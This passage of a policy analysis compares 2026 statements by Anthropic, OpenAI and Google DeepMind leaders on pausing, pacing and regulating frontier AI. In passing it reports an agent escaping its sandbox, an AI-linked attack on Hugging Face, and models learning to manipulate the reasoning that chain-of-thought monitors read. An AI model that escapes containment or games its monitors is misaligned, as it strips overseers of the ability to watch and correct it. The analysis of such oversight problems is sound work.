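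The analogy assumes that the fog never lifts, but Amodei argues that research on current models improves visibility, and that a slower driver would see the edge in time to brake. If Häggström is right that the edge could be anywhere, including just ahead, then 50 is too fast. Neither can show how far away the edge is, and that uncertainty seems a better argument for stopping than for driving on slowly, unless another developer would carry on and cause the catastrophe anyway, which is roughly what Anthropic thinks.

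### Five principles for a law

Eleven weeks after the first essay, on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from a plan for the industry to an outline for legislation. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, summarises the five principles, which come to roughly this:

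- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses every frontier model when it begins training or internal use, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or outside testers licensed by them, test the models for severe dangers. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company has to accept the outside assessors that Anthropic took on voluntarily.
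- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a company must wait before it uses a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier:** a company cannot train or deploy a model that reaches set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Attention to internal models is a clear improvement on rules that apply only once a model is released. Those rules would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

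Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable in court if they failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much else in the essay, strongly agreed with both points. Both provisions also make it harder to dismiss the plan as an attempt to write convenient rules for Anthropic, which would find it easier to operate under one national law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

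#### The speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code for filtering training data, or to make the calculations on their chips more efficient, and he considers this unremarkable. The other extreme is what he calls "full RSI", where a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

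A law has to draw a line between these. Amodei proposes a waiting period rather than a list of research tasks AI may do, which would be hopeless because the tasks change every few months. A company that finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, it could not use the model to develop its successors until 30 April. Its researchers could still use the previous model in the meantime, so work on the next one would continue, but more slowly. People would have two months to examine the new model before it helped build others. That matters because a hidden fault in a model that writes training code could pass into everything the model helps build.

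Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Researchers at these companies use AI for much of their daily work, and someone would have to decide whether a model that fixes a bug in shared software has "enhanced" its successor. A company might also release a series of modest upgrades, none significant enough to trigger the rule. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, which is one reason the principles depend on each other.

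Anthropic set itself a much shorter period without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress would take place during each wait. He considered both assumptions generous to Anthropic. Even so, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months.

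The same sum gives a much longer delay for the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to about a year to a year and a half, close to the extra time Amodei hopes for. Unless the agency lengthened the waits, the real gain would be smaller, because companies would keep working with their older models. Still, the total suggests that the proposal is serious and that the 14-day version is mainly a trial of the procedure.

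Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Kaplan's February argument supports the opposite conclusion, because a delay by Anthropic alone might not delay the disaster.

#### The principle on pacing

In September Amodei suggested two ways to limit the overall pace. Governments could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or they could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety. By November he preferred blocking models. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a cap slows careful and careless companies equally, whereas a company facing a safety threshold can move ahead by making its model safer. Parekh writes that such thresholds,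 together with the power to stop training runs, come close to a "license to train".

The proposed law also comes close to the pledge that Anthropic gave up in February. Under both, a company cannot move to a more capable model until its safety measures are good enough. The 2023 pledge bound only Anthropic and let it judge its own measures, whereas the law would have an agency judge and would bind every frontier company. Binding every company removes Kaplan's objection that competitors would blaze ahead, at least for American competitors.

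This makes Anthropic's change of position look more consistent than it did in February. The company still holds that inadequate safety should stop a training run, but it no longer offers to be the only one that stops. The drawback is that this version binds nobody until Congress passes it and the president signs it, whereas a company can carry out its own pledge at once.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

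Amodei also gives his clearest rejection of a pause in the second essay, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Amodei's reasons are mostly about whether a pause is desirable. His claim that one is infeasible depends on the assumption that authoritarian states would not join, and how far competition with China should limit a slowdown is a separate question. His wording is also broader than his proposals. A law that blocks training until safety catches up would pause any company that failed the test, and if all of them failed, it would pause frontier development in the United States. Amodei opposes a general halt that does not depend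 on how safe the models are.

He also wants to keep Anthropic in the race because he thinks a company that succeeds while building carefully shows that careful methods are practical, and others copy them. He calls this the "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

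Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also notes that Amodei concedes the strategy works to some extent from second place. That is a good point, because it means Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing its influence.

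The promise in brackets is unilateral and does not mention OpenAI or China. It is consistent with the argument that a careful company makes things worse by stopping alone, because that argument holds only if careful developers produce safer AI than careless ones. If nobody can build AI safely, care makes no difference, and Anthropic has no reason to stay in the race.

But this promise commits Anthropic to almost nothing. Its leaders would have to conclude that safe AI is impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody yet knows how to build it. No experiment could prove it impossible. After any number of failures, they could reasonably say that the next method might work. They also have strong reasons to say so, because Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market and its strategy rests on the belief that safe AI is possible. No one outside the company has a say in the decision.

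### The remarks of December 2026

Six days after the second essay, Amodei appeared to soften his position. On the evening of 6 December, US Eastern time, he wrote on social media that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. He thought such a pause extremely unlikely, and even less likely to last, but worth attempting, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

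Amodei considered it more realistic to slow AI down worldwide by several means at once. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists national regulation, controls on chip exports, quicker adoption of safeguards, and limits on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He had argued in September that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. By December, he hoped these measures could provide that much time in an optimistic scenario, with a smaller chance of more.

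News organisations differed on what Dario Amodei had said. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, stressed his support for a pause, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026) added that he had ruled out a halt by the United States alone. Both accounts are fair, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026) wrongly reported that the industry, including Anthropic, should slow down only as part of a verified global effort. His condition about China applies only to a full pause, and Anthropic had just postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

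The December remarks agree with the November essay on feasibility, since an extremely unlikely pause is close to infeasible. They differ somewhat on whether a pause would be desirable. China's participation would remove the fear that an authoritarian state would build AI first, but a global pause would still delay AI's benefits, and Amodei still believes that AI can be built safely. If those were strong reasons against any pause in November, they still were in December.

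Most likely, "undesirable" was too broad a word, and he meant the kind of pause that critics were asking Anthropic to begin alone. In June, Anthropic had named the same conditions for a real pause, so he probably had not changed his mind in six days.

| Statement | What sets it off | What follows | Must others act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, September 2023 | Safety measures are not adequate for the next model | Anthropic does not train it | No, but Anthropic could revise the pledge if rivals made no similar one |
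| Proposed law, November 2026 | A model's capabilities outrun its safety | An agency blocks training or deployment | Yes, legislators |
| "We would stop", November 2026 | Anthropic comes to believe that safe AI is impossible | Anthropic stops | No |
| Post of 6 December 2026 | The world agrees on a verifiable pause | Anthropic pauses with everyone else | Yes, including China |

The most likely emergency is that Anthropic's safeguards fall behind its models when there is no law from Congress and no agreement from China. The 2023 pledge covered this case. Of the later statements, only the February policy applies to it, and its promise to delay is narrower. Anthropic may well slow down anyway, as it did in November, but it would do so by choice.

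## OpenAI: agree on limits as models grow more capable

Five years before Anthropic made its pledge, OpenAI promised that under certain conditions it would stop trying to build AGI first and help a rival do so. Altman left that promise out of the principles he published in April 2026. He and OpenAI's other leaders now want all frontier companies to agree on limits to what they build, and to raise those limits as safety improves.

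### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first.

Under this promise, the leading project would have continued, perhaps faster, with help from OpenAI's researchers, so it was not a promise to pause AI development. With one fewer competitor, though, the project would have had more time to spend on safety. The promise did not depend on what any third company did.

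The Charter suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It doesn't specify who would estimate that chance or decide whether a rival is safety-conscious. In practice, OpenAI's own leaders would have had to conclude that a competitor was both ahead of them and trustworthy. Suppose they gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI 65%. Anthropic would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could still argue that Anthropic would not build AGI first.

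No OpenAI leader seems to have declared the condition met, though the company continued to present the clause as a real safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the OpenAI post quoted in the 2023 pause letter, lists the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the arrangements meant to give the company the right incentives.

The five principles that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* on 26 April 2026 don't include the clause. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman promised in the same post to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but didn't mention the Charter or explain the omission.

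A post on his personal blog earlier that month may explain why. Euronews reported that he had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people "do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. On that view, helping one rival build AGI first would be a mistake, even if that rival were careful.

Money may be another reason. By late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Few investors would pay that for a company that might start working for its main competitor. The clause had probably been unworkable for years, so dropping it made OpenAI's position more honest. But the clause was also the only promise OpenAI had made about what it would do if a safer company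 pulled ahead.

### A decision for the whole field

In November 2025, OpenAI's leaders still treated a slowdown as something for the world to decide later. The company's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and said that safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as recursive self-improvement came nearer. It also said that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, though deployment is a late stage at which to apply such a rule.

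A forecast in the same post helps explain why OpenAI was not in more of a hurry. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 it announced that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Having underestimated its technology by that much, OpenAI has good reason to want a way of slowing down, and reason to doubt that it will recognise in time when to do so.

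In his April principles, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This implies a temporary pause, but Altman did not say what would trigger one or who would announce it.

In the same post, Altman again defended releasing stronger systems step by step. He recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and called this "a misplaced worry". He seems to have learned from GPT-2 that holding back can be a mistake, but that lesson is less useful for models that can do damage before anyone releases them.

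Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects. They said one of its goals should be to make joint action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". They thought this was necessary because companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure to compete.

However, the first of OpenAI's three goals was to build an automated AI researcher, the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary. Altman and Pachocki believed that AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and that AI research done by AI would soon determine the pace of progress.

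Their defence is that alignment is a hard research problem, and that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on it. This defence holds only if automated researchers improve safety faster than they improve capabilities. The same system can do both kinds of work, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to use it for the more profitable kind.

OpenAI adopted the word "pacing" on 18 August, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it was concerned about the Hugging Face incident and about preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks. The company now linked its pace to dangers it had found in its own models, which was a change from the year before.

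### What OpenAI said it would do alone

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) warned in the essay *An Alien Mind* that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. They spent the night at the office, wondering how to alert people.

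In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the essay's most important promise, that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Pachocki believed that broader interventions were also required. Internal results had led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement.

Pachocki also conceded that OpenAI was losing one of its main safety tools, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reports that he called the method's reliability "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. On the day he published the essay, OpenAI said that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human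 work.

Mowshowitz admired Pachocki's candour but questioned OpenAI's priorities. Pachocki had written that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but did not prioritise this because self-improvement and automated alignment research were more urgent. Mowshowitz would prefer AI that was worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or medical research. His objection is useful because it means OpenAI could unilaterally slow the most dangerous kind of progress while continuing with the rest.

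On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the company's policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane promised to work for international ways to determine "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane wrote that companies should put certain safety standards first if they could not meet them without slowing the growth of capabilities, and that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

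Lehane also made a unilateral promise that OpenAI would slow or stop developing or deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. He added that the company had done this before and that its Preparedness Framework required it.

As written, this is close to the pledge that Anthropic withdrew in February. It applies to development as well as release, and it does not depend on rivals doing the same. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides what "unacceptable" and "sufficiently" mean.

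Lehane's position on regulation is better evidence that OpenAI has changed its mind. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had argued that AI at roughly its level then needed little extra regulation, and certainly not a "50-state patchwork", though it made an exception for superintelligence. Lehane now asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements for the handful of companies at the frontier. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, including four California bills, some of which it had not endorsed before. None of the four would directly slow development, but two concern the independent assessors and auditors that an enforceable slowdown would need. A law would also bind OpenAI even if its leaders changed their minds again.

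### "Slower than it otherwise could be"

At a staff meeting that week, Altman said that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs, but acknowledged that agreement might be difficult because competitors could refuse (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, drawing on a Bloomberg report). OpenAI also confirmed that it had already paused some internal training runs. If competitors did refuse, the promises Pachocki and Lehane had just made would matter more than the talks, because OpenAI could keep those promises by itself.

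On 13 September, the day after he endorsed Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that AI progress would continue to be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Huamani adds that Altman thought pacing "well worth this cost" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) noted that he was echoing Amodei's language.

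Altman meant something weaker than Amodei did, though. Amodei wanted limits on the rate of progress itself, whereas Altman described the delay as a side effect of careful work. Any company that spends a week testing a model moves more slowly than it could. Altman's statement includes no target speed, and nobody outside OpenAI can observe how fast it would have gone without the extra precautions. If the precautions came to take little time or effort, or if AI carried them out, Altman's kind of pacing might hardly slow development.

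He was more definite about oversight, and had already promised to accept embedded evaluators. He also welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### The proposal of 30 November

Hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI made its own proposal for the industry. Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* together with the company. They considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles:

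- The limits can loosen over time, as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
- A company should have to show that it has enough safeguards in place before it moves past each limit.

Suppose the frontier companies agreed on a first limit and one of them planned a model that would exceed it. That company would have to present evidence, for instance that people could still follow what the model was doing and that the model could not leave its test environment. If the evidence was good enough, the company could go ahead until the next limit. Otherwise it would have to stay below the first and work on its safeguards.

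Altman and Brockman wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI's main monitoring method was becoming less reliable. If he was right, the first limit may be close, and OpenAI is one of the few companies that can tell how close it is.

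#### Why limit an AI that does what people want?

Altman and Brockman claimed that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their concern goes beyond most arguments for slowing down, which assume that the danger comes from misaligned systems.

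The reason for a limit remains even if a perfectly aligned system would do what people wanted, including handing back control whenever they asked. People who could not understand the system could not check that it was perfectly aligned. They would be trusting it to hand back control, so they would not be in control themselves, even if the outcome was good.

This argument also separates OpenAI's proposal from Amodei's. Under his principle on pacing, a company can move to any level of capability if its safety keeps up. Altman and Brockman think people have to keep up as well. But their version has an obvious loophole, because people become more capable when they use AI. A company could argue that each new product had raised human abilities and that the limit should therefore rise too, in which case the limit would not restrain anyone.

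#### "We would rather never build superintelligence"

Altman and Brockman said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it and lose "humanity's control over its own future". They thought every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment.

OpenAI's commitment does not depend on rivals, and in one respect it is stronger than Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It would apply if the only available method gave up human control, even if OpenAI still thought safe superintelligence might be possible.

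But the statement is about a choice between two certain outcomes, and no company is likely to face such a choice. OpenAI's leaders will more probably have to decide whether to train a system with, say, a 5% chance of escaping human control while a competitor prepares to train something similar. Altman and Brockman did not say how much risk would make them refuse, so a leader who sincerely held their view could accept a 5% risk or refuse a 0.5% one.

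#### What the proposal leaves open

Constantin points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies observed it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Society should have a say in the final answer, but the companies could have proposed a first limit to start the discussion.

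OpenAI had also left the timing open in its February 2023 post, writing only "at some point." By November 2026, Altman was clearer about what to limit and how a company might earn the right to go further, but he still gave no number or date.

The two men wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not be left behind. As an example, they cited OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". But the pause also shows that OpenAI could stop for a while on its own. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, jokingly portrayed Altman as waiting for someone who could do something about the problem. Altman can slow OpenAI's development, but not Google's or Anthropic's.

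Even with an agreed limit and an auditor, the second principle could fail. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published an argument against pacing by safety cases on the same day. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considered a system in which a company has to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover objected that:

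- This might slow development too late. A driver who waits until the edge of a cliff before braking may find that the brakes are weaker than expected.
- Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under great pressure to let progress continue.

OpenAI's proposal partly avoids the first problem, because its limits concern capability and could apply before deployment, but it does not avoid the second. If nobody can make a convincing case, an honest auditor would have to refuse every model beyond a certain point, and the proposal would become a pause. A more accommodating auditor would approve the models and let the companies continue. Altman and Brockman did not say which kind of auditor they would want, but it is hard to imagine that they expected one who would force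 a pause.

### The warnings that executives set aside

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) gives some evidence of how OpenAI's leaders acted when safety conflicted with a release date. It reports that two employees warned top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

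Executives had already heard that monitoring was inadequate, which complicates OpenAI's own account that managers missed the significance of the early signs. The employees had identified a weakness that mattered, since OpenAI later concluded that better monitoring would have given earlier warning.

杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, adds that outside researchers had found flaws that exposed staff messages, source code and users' chat logs. The researchers said OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised similar concerns internally before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

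Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety and took every report and concern seriously. He said that staff had channels for raising problems and that OpenAI acted at once when outside researchers reported a flaw. The company had been improving its security as its models grew more capable, he said, but recognised that it had to do so faster, and it had already slowed some of its AI development.

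Those assurances are mostly about OpenAI's procedures, but the two employees had used a procedure and reached the right people, and by their account nothing changed. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, thought the company should replace its management. That is a lot to conclude from two employees' emails, and executives at any large company receive warnings that turn out to be wrong. But OpenAI's executives reportedly wanted to release the models on time and did not argue that the monitoring was good enough, and that reasoning is more worrying than the decision itself.

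OpenAI's leaders may have learned from the episode, which took place before the company's promises of August and September. But under those promises, the company still decides when a risk is unacceptable. OpenAI staff told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. This does not show that Brockman answered the emails, but it does mean that Brockman, one of the two men who signed the November proposal, had been largely responsible for security while the company was running agents with what it later admitted were too few safeguards.

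## Google DeepMind: slow down near AGI if everyone else does

Demis Hassabis discussed a pause a year before the 2023 open letter. In March 2022 the mathematician Hannah Fry, who presents DeepMind's podcast, asked him whether the company had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. "Potentially," he said, adding that he had always imagined that as AGI came closer, it might be best to stop improving the performance of AI systems for a while. Researchers could then examine the systems in minute detail, and perhaps even prove things about them mathematically, to learn their limits.

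Hassabis thought the world's greatest minds should join in. He had already told Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, that this was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous and then unsolved problem about prime numbers.

Amodei wants extra time so that developers can find and fix faults in their models. Hassabis was hoping for something closer to a guarantee. A proof covers every case, whereas a test covers only the cases someone thought to try. But proving that a model is safe requires first defining safety mathematically, which may be harder than the proof itself for a system that writes code, gives advice and makes plans.

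Hassabis also described some signs that AGI was approaching. He expected a middle zone in which AI would start to feel "interesting and strange". He was looking out for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, or a system that chose its own problem to solve. He did not suggest a test for these signs or say who would judge them, though a scientist might well recognise them.

OpenAI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 probably wouldn't count as one of Hassabis's signs. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he distinguished between solving existing problems and coming up with the question or the theory in the first place. He called the second "much much harder" and the highest level of scientific creativity, according to the Forum's transcript. If he is right, his signs could come too late for a pause before AGI, because a system that invents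 sound theories might already be AGI.

### The hunger strike outside DeepMind

By 2025 Hassabis was pessimistic about getting countries to cooperate. That February the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement at an AI summit in Paris. Hassabis told Axios (2025) that rules for AI had "to be international" but that the world seemed to find that very difficult, and he cited climate as an example.

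On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop immediately. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second hunger strike outside DeepMind's London headquarters, as The SF Standard (2025) reported.

Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter did. He wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Particle News described this as a demand to halt new releases, which would have been weaker, and reported that DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

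DeepMind could have made this promise without changing anything it was doing, so refusing it was harder to justify than refusing to stop alone. But the other companies were very unlikely to agree unless the US government told them to. Trazzi might have done better to ask Hassabis to press governments to stop everyone.

### The exchanges at Davos

Four months later, at Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company were prepared to stop building bigger models for a while, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied. This was close to the answer Trazzi had wanted, but there is no evidence that the strike prompted it, and Hassabis had held a similar view since at least 2022.

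Hassabis's answer was a little weaker than what Trazzi had asked for, because Trazzi wanted a promise about what DeepMind would do and Hassabis said what he would recommend. But Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive, so his recommendation would have had a lot of influence there.

The rest of his answer is in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis had long dreamed that as AGI approached, researchers would take "the final steps" together in an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and share. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would also take part. The pause he pictured would therefore lead into a joint project to build AGI.

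He then added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. Read strictly, this requires every country with a serious AI industry to pause, but the mention of minimum standards could mean that agreement on some basic safety rules would be enough.

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, chaired another session with Hassabis and Amodei. Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good for society, but that it would require some coordination. He thought AGI was five to ten years away. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and asked why they couldn't slow down to it.

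When Minton Beddoes said, "Well, you could just slow down," Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to reach. He said that if America didn't sell them advanced chips, this would become "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out.

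Amodei's answer leaves out OpenAI, Meta and Musk, who might not have wanted to let him and Hassabis work it out. But it is more useful than Hassabis's in one way, because it replaces "the whole world" with a short list of companies and a decision that the US government could make alone.

Hassabis was more willing to welcome a slowdown that didn't require companies to agree. Shortages of memory chips and other components were making it harder to scale AI quickly, and he said before the meeting that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A shortage affects every company at about the same time, so none has to go first or trust the others.

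### "I would if everyone would"

AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis's reply to Chang, but Wright called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other players to agree any time soon. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described Hassabis and Amodei as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

Hassabis said he would want to join a pause if everyone else paused. If he meant it, the situation is what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each player would rather cooperate as long as the others do. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit, because in that game a company does best by carrying on while its rivals stop, so it would carry on even if everyone else paused. The scores below are invented, and only their order matters.

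| What the company does | Its score if the rival pauses | Its score if the rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Carries on, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Carries on, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, carrying on scores higher whatever the rival does. Talking won't change that, so somebody has to enforce the pause. In the assurance game, the best choice depends on what the company expects its rival to do. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* on average, and carrying on is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is *q* + 2. Pausing is better once *q* is above two-thirds.

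This makes the best case for Hassabis's answer. If his words raised a rival's estimate of the chance that Google would join a pause from 50% to 70%, that would change what the rival should do. A leader who said nothing would leave the others to assume the worst. The answer would also make it embarrassing for Google to be the last company to refuse. Wanting a joint pause while declining to stop alone isn't hypocritical, any more than it is for a country to negotiate about weapons it still has.

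But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing. Saying it requires no sacrifice and makes the company look responsible, and the company can expect that nobody will ever ask it to follow through. So rivals can't tell from Hassabis's answer which game Google is playing, and a sensible rival would not raise *q* much.

The word "everyone" also makes it unlikely that Hassabis's statement will be tested. If ten companies and governments each had a 90% chance of agreeing to slow down, independently of the others, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time, and a single refusal would excuse the other nine. Hassabis didn't say who had to be included, so he could cite anyone who hadn't joined as a reason not to slow down.

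A company could make the same offer in a form that others could test by signing an agreement to pause that names the other parties and takes effect only when all of them have signed. Economists call this an assurance contract. Some crowdfunding sites work the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. The company would still never have to stop alone, but it would have to settle who counts as everyone, what they have to stop and how to check that they have. A leader who is sincere about "I would if everyone would" has no obvious reason to refuse such a contract in principle, though they could easily disagree about the terms.

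### The standards body

Hassabis took a step in that direction on 14 July 2026, when he proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. His model was FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose models passed certain thresholds on them would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could take further steps, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary".

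The slowdown takes up part of one sentence in the essay, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) put it in the opening line. Semafor wrote of a possible "mandated pause", which is stronger than anything in the essay.

Still, the proposal improves on the Davos answer. The benchmarks would determine which companies had to take part, and a body with independent experts on its board could decide when to slow down. But the proposal has no trigger more definite than "the seriousness of the situation" and no account of how the slowdown would end.

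Hassabis also didn't explain how the body would make an unwilling lab slow down. The only sanction he described was keeping a model off the American market, which would not cover models that a lab keeps internal. The body would also probably get most of its money from the industry, so it would depend on the companies it is supposed to check, the same problem Karpf saw with embedded evaluators.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and competing labs, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. According to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Altman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya praised the idea.

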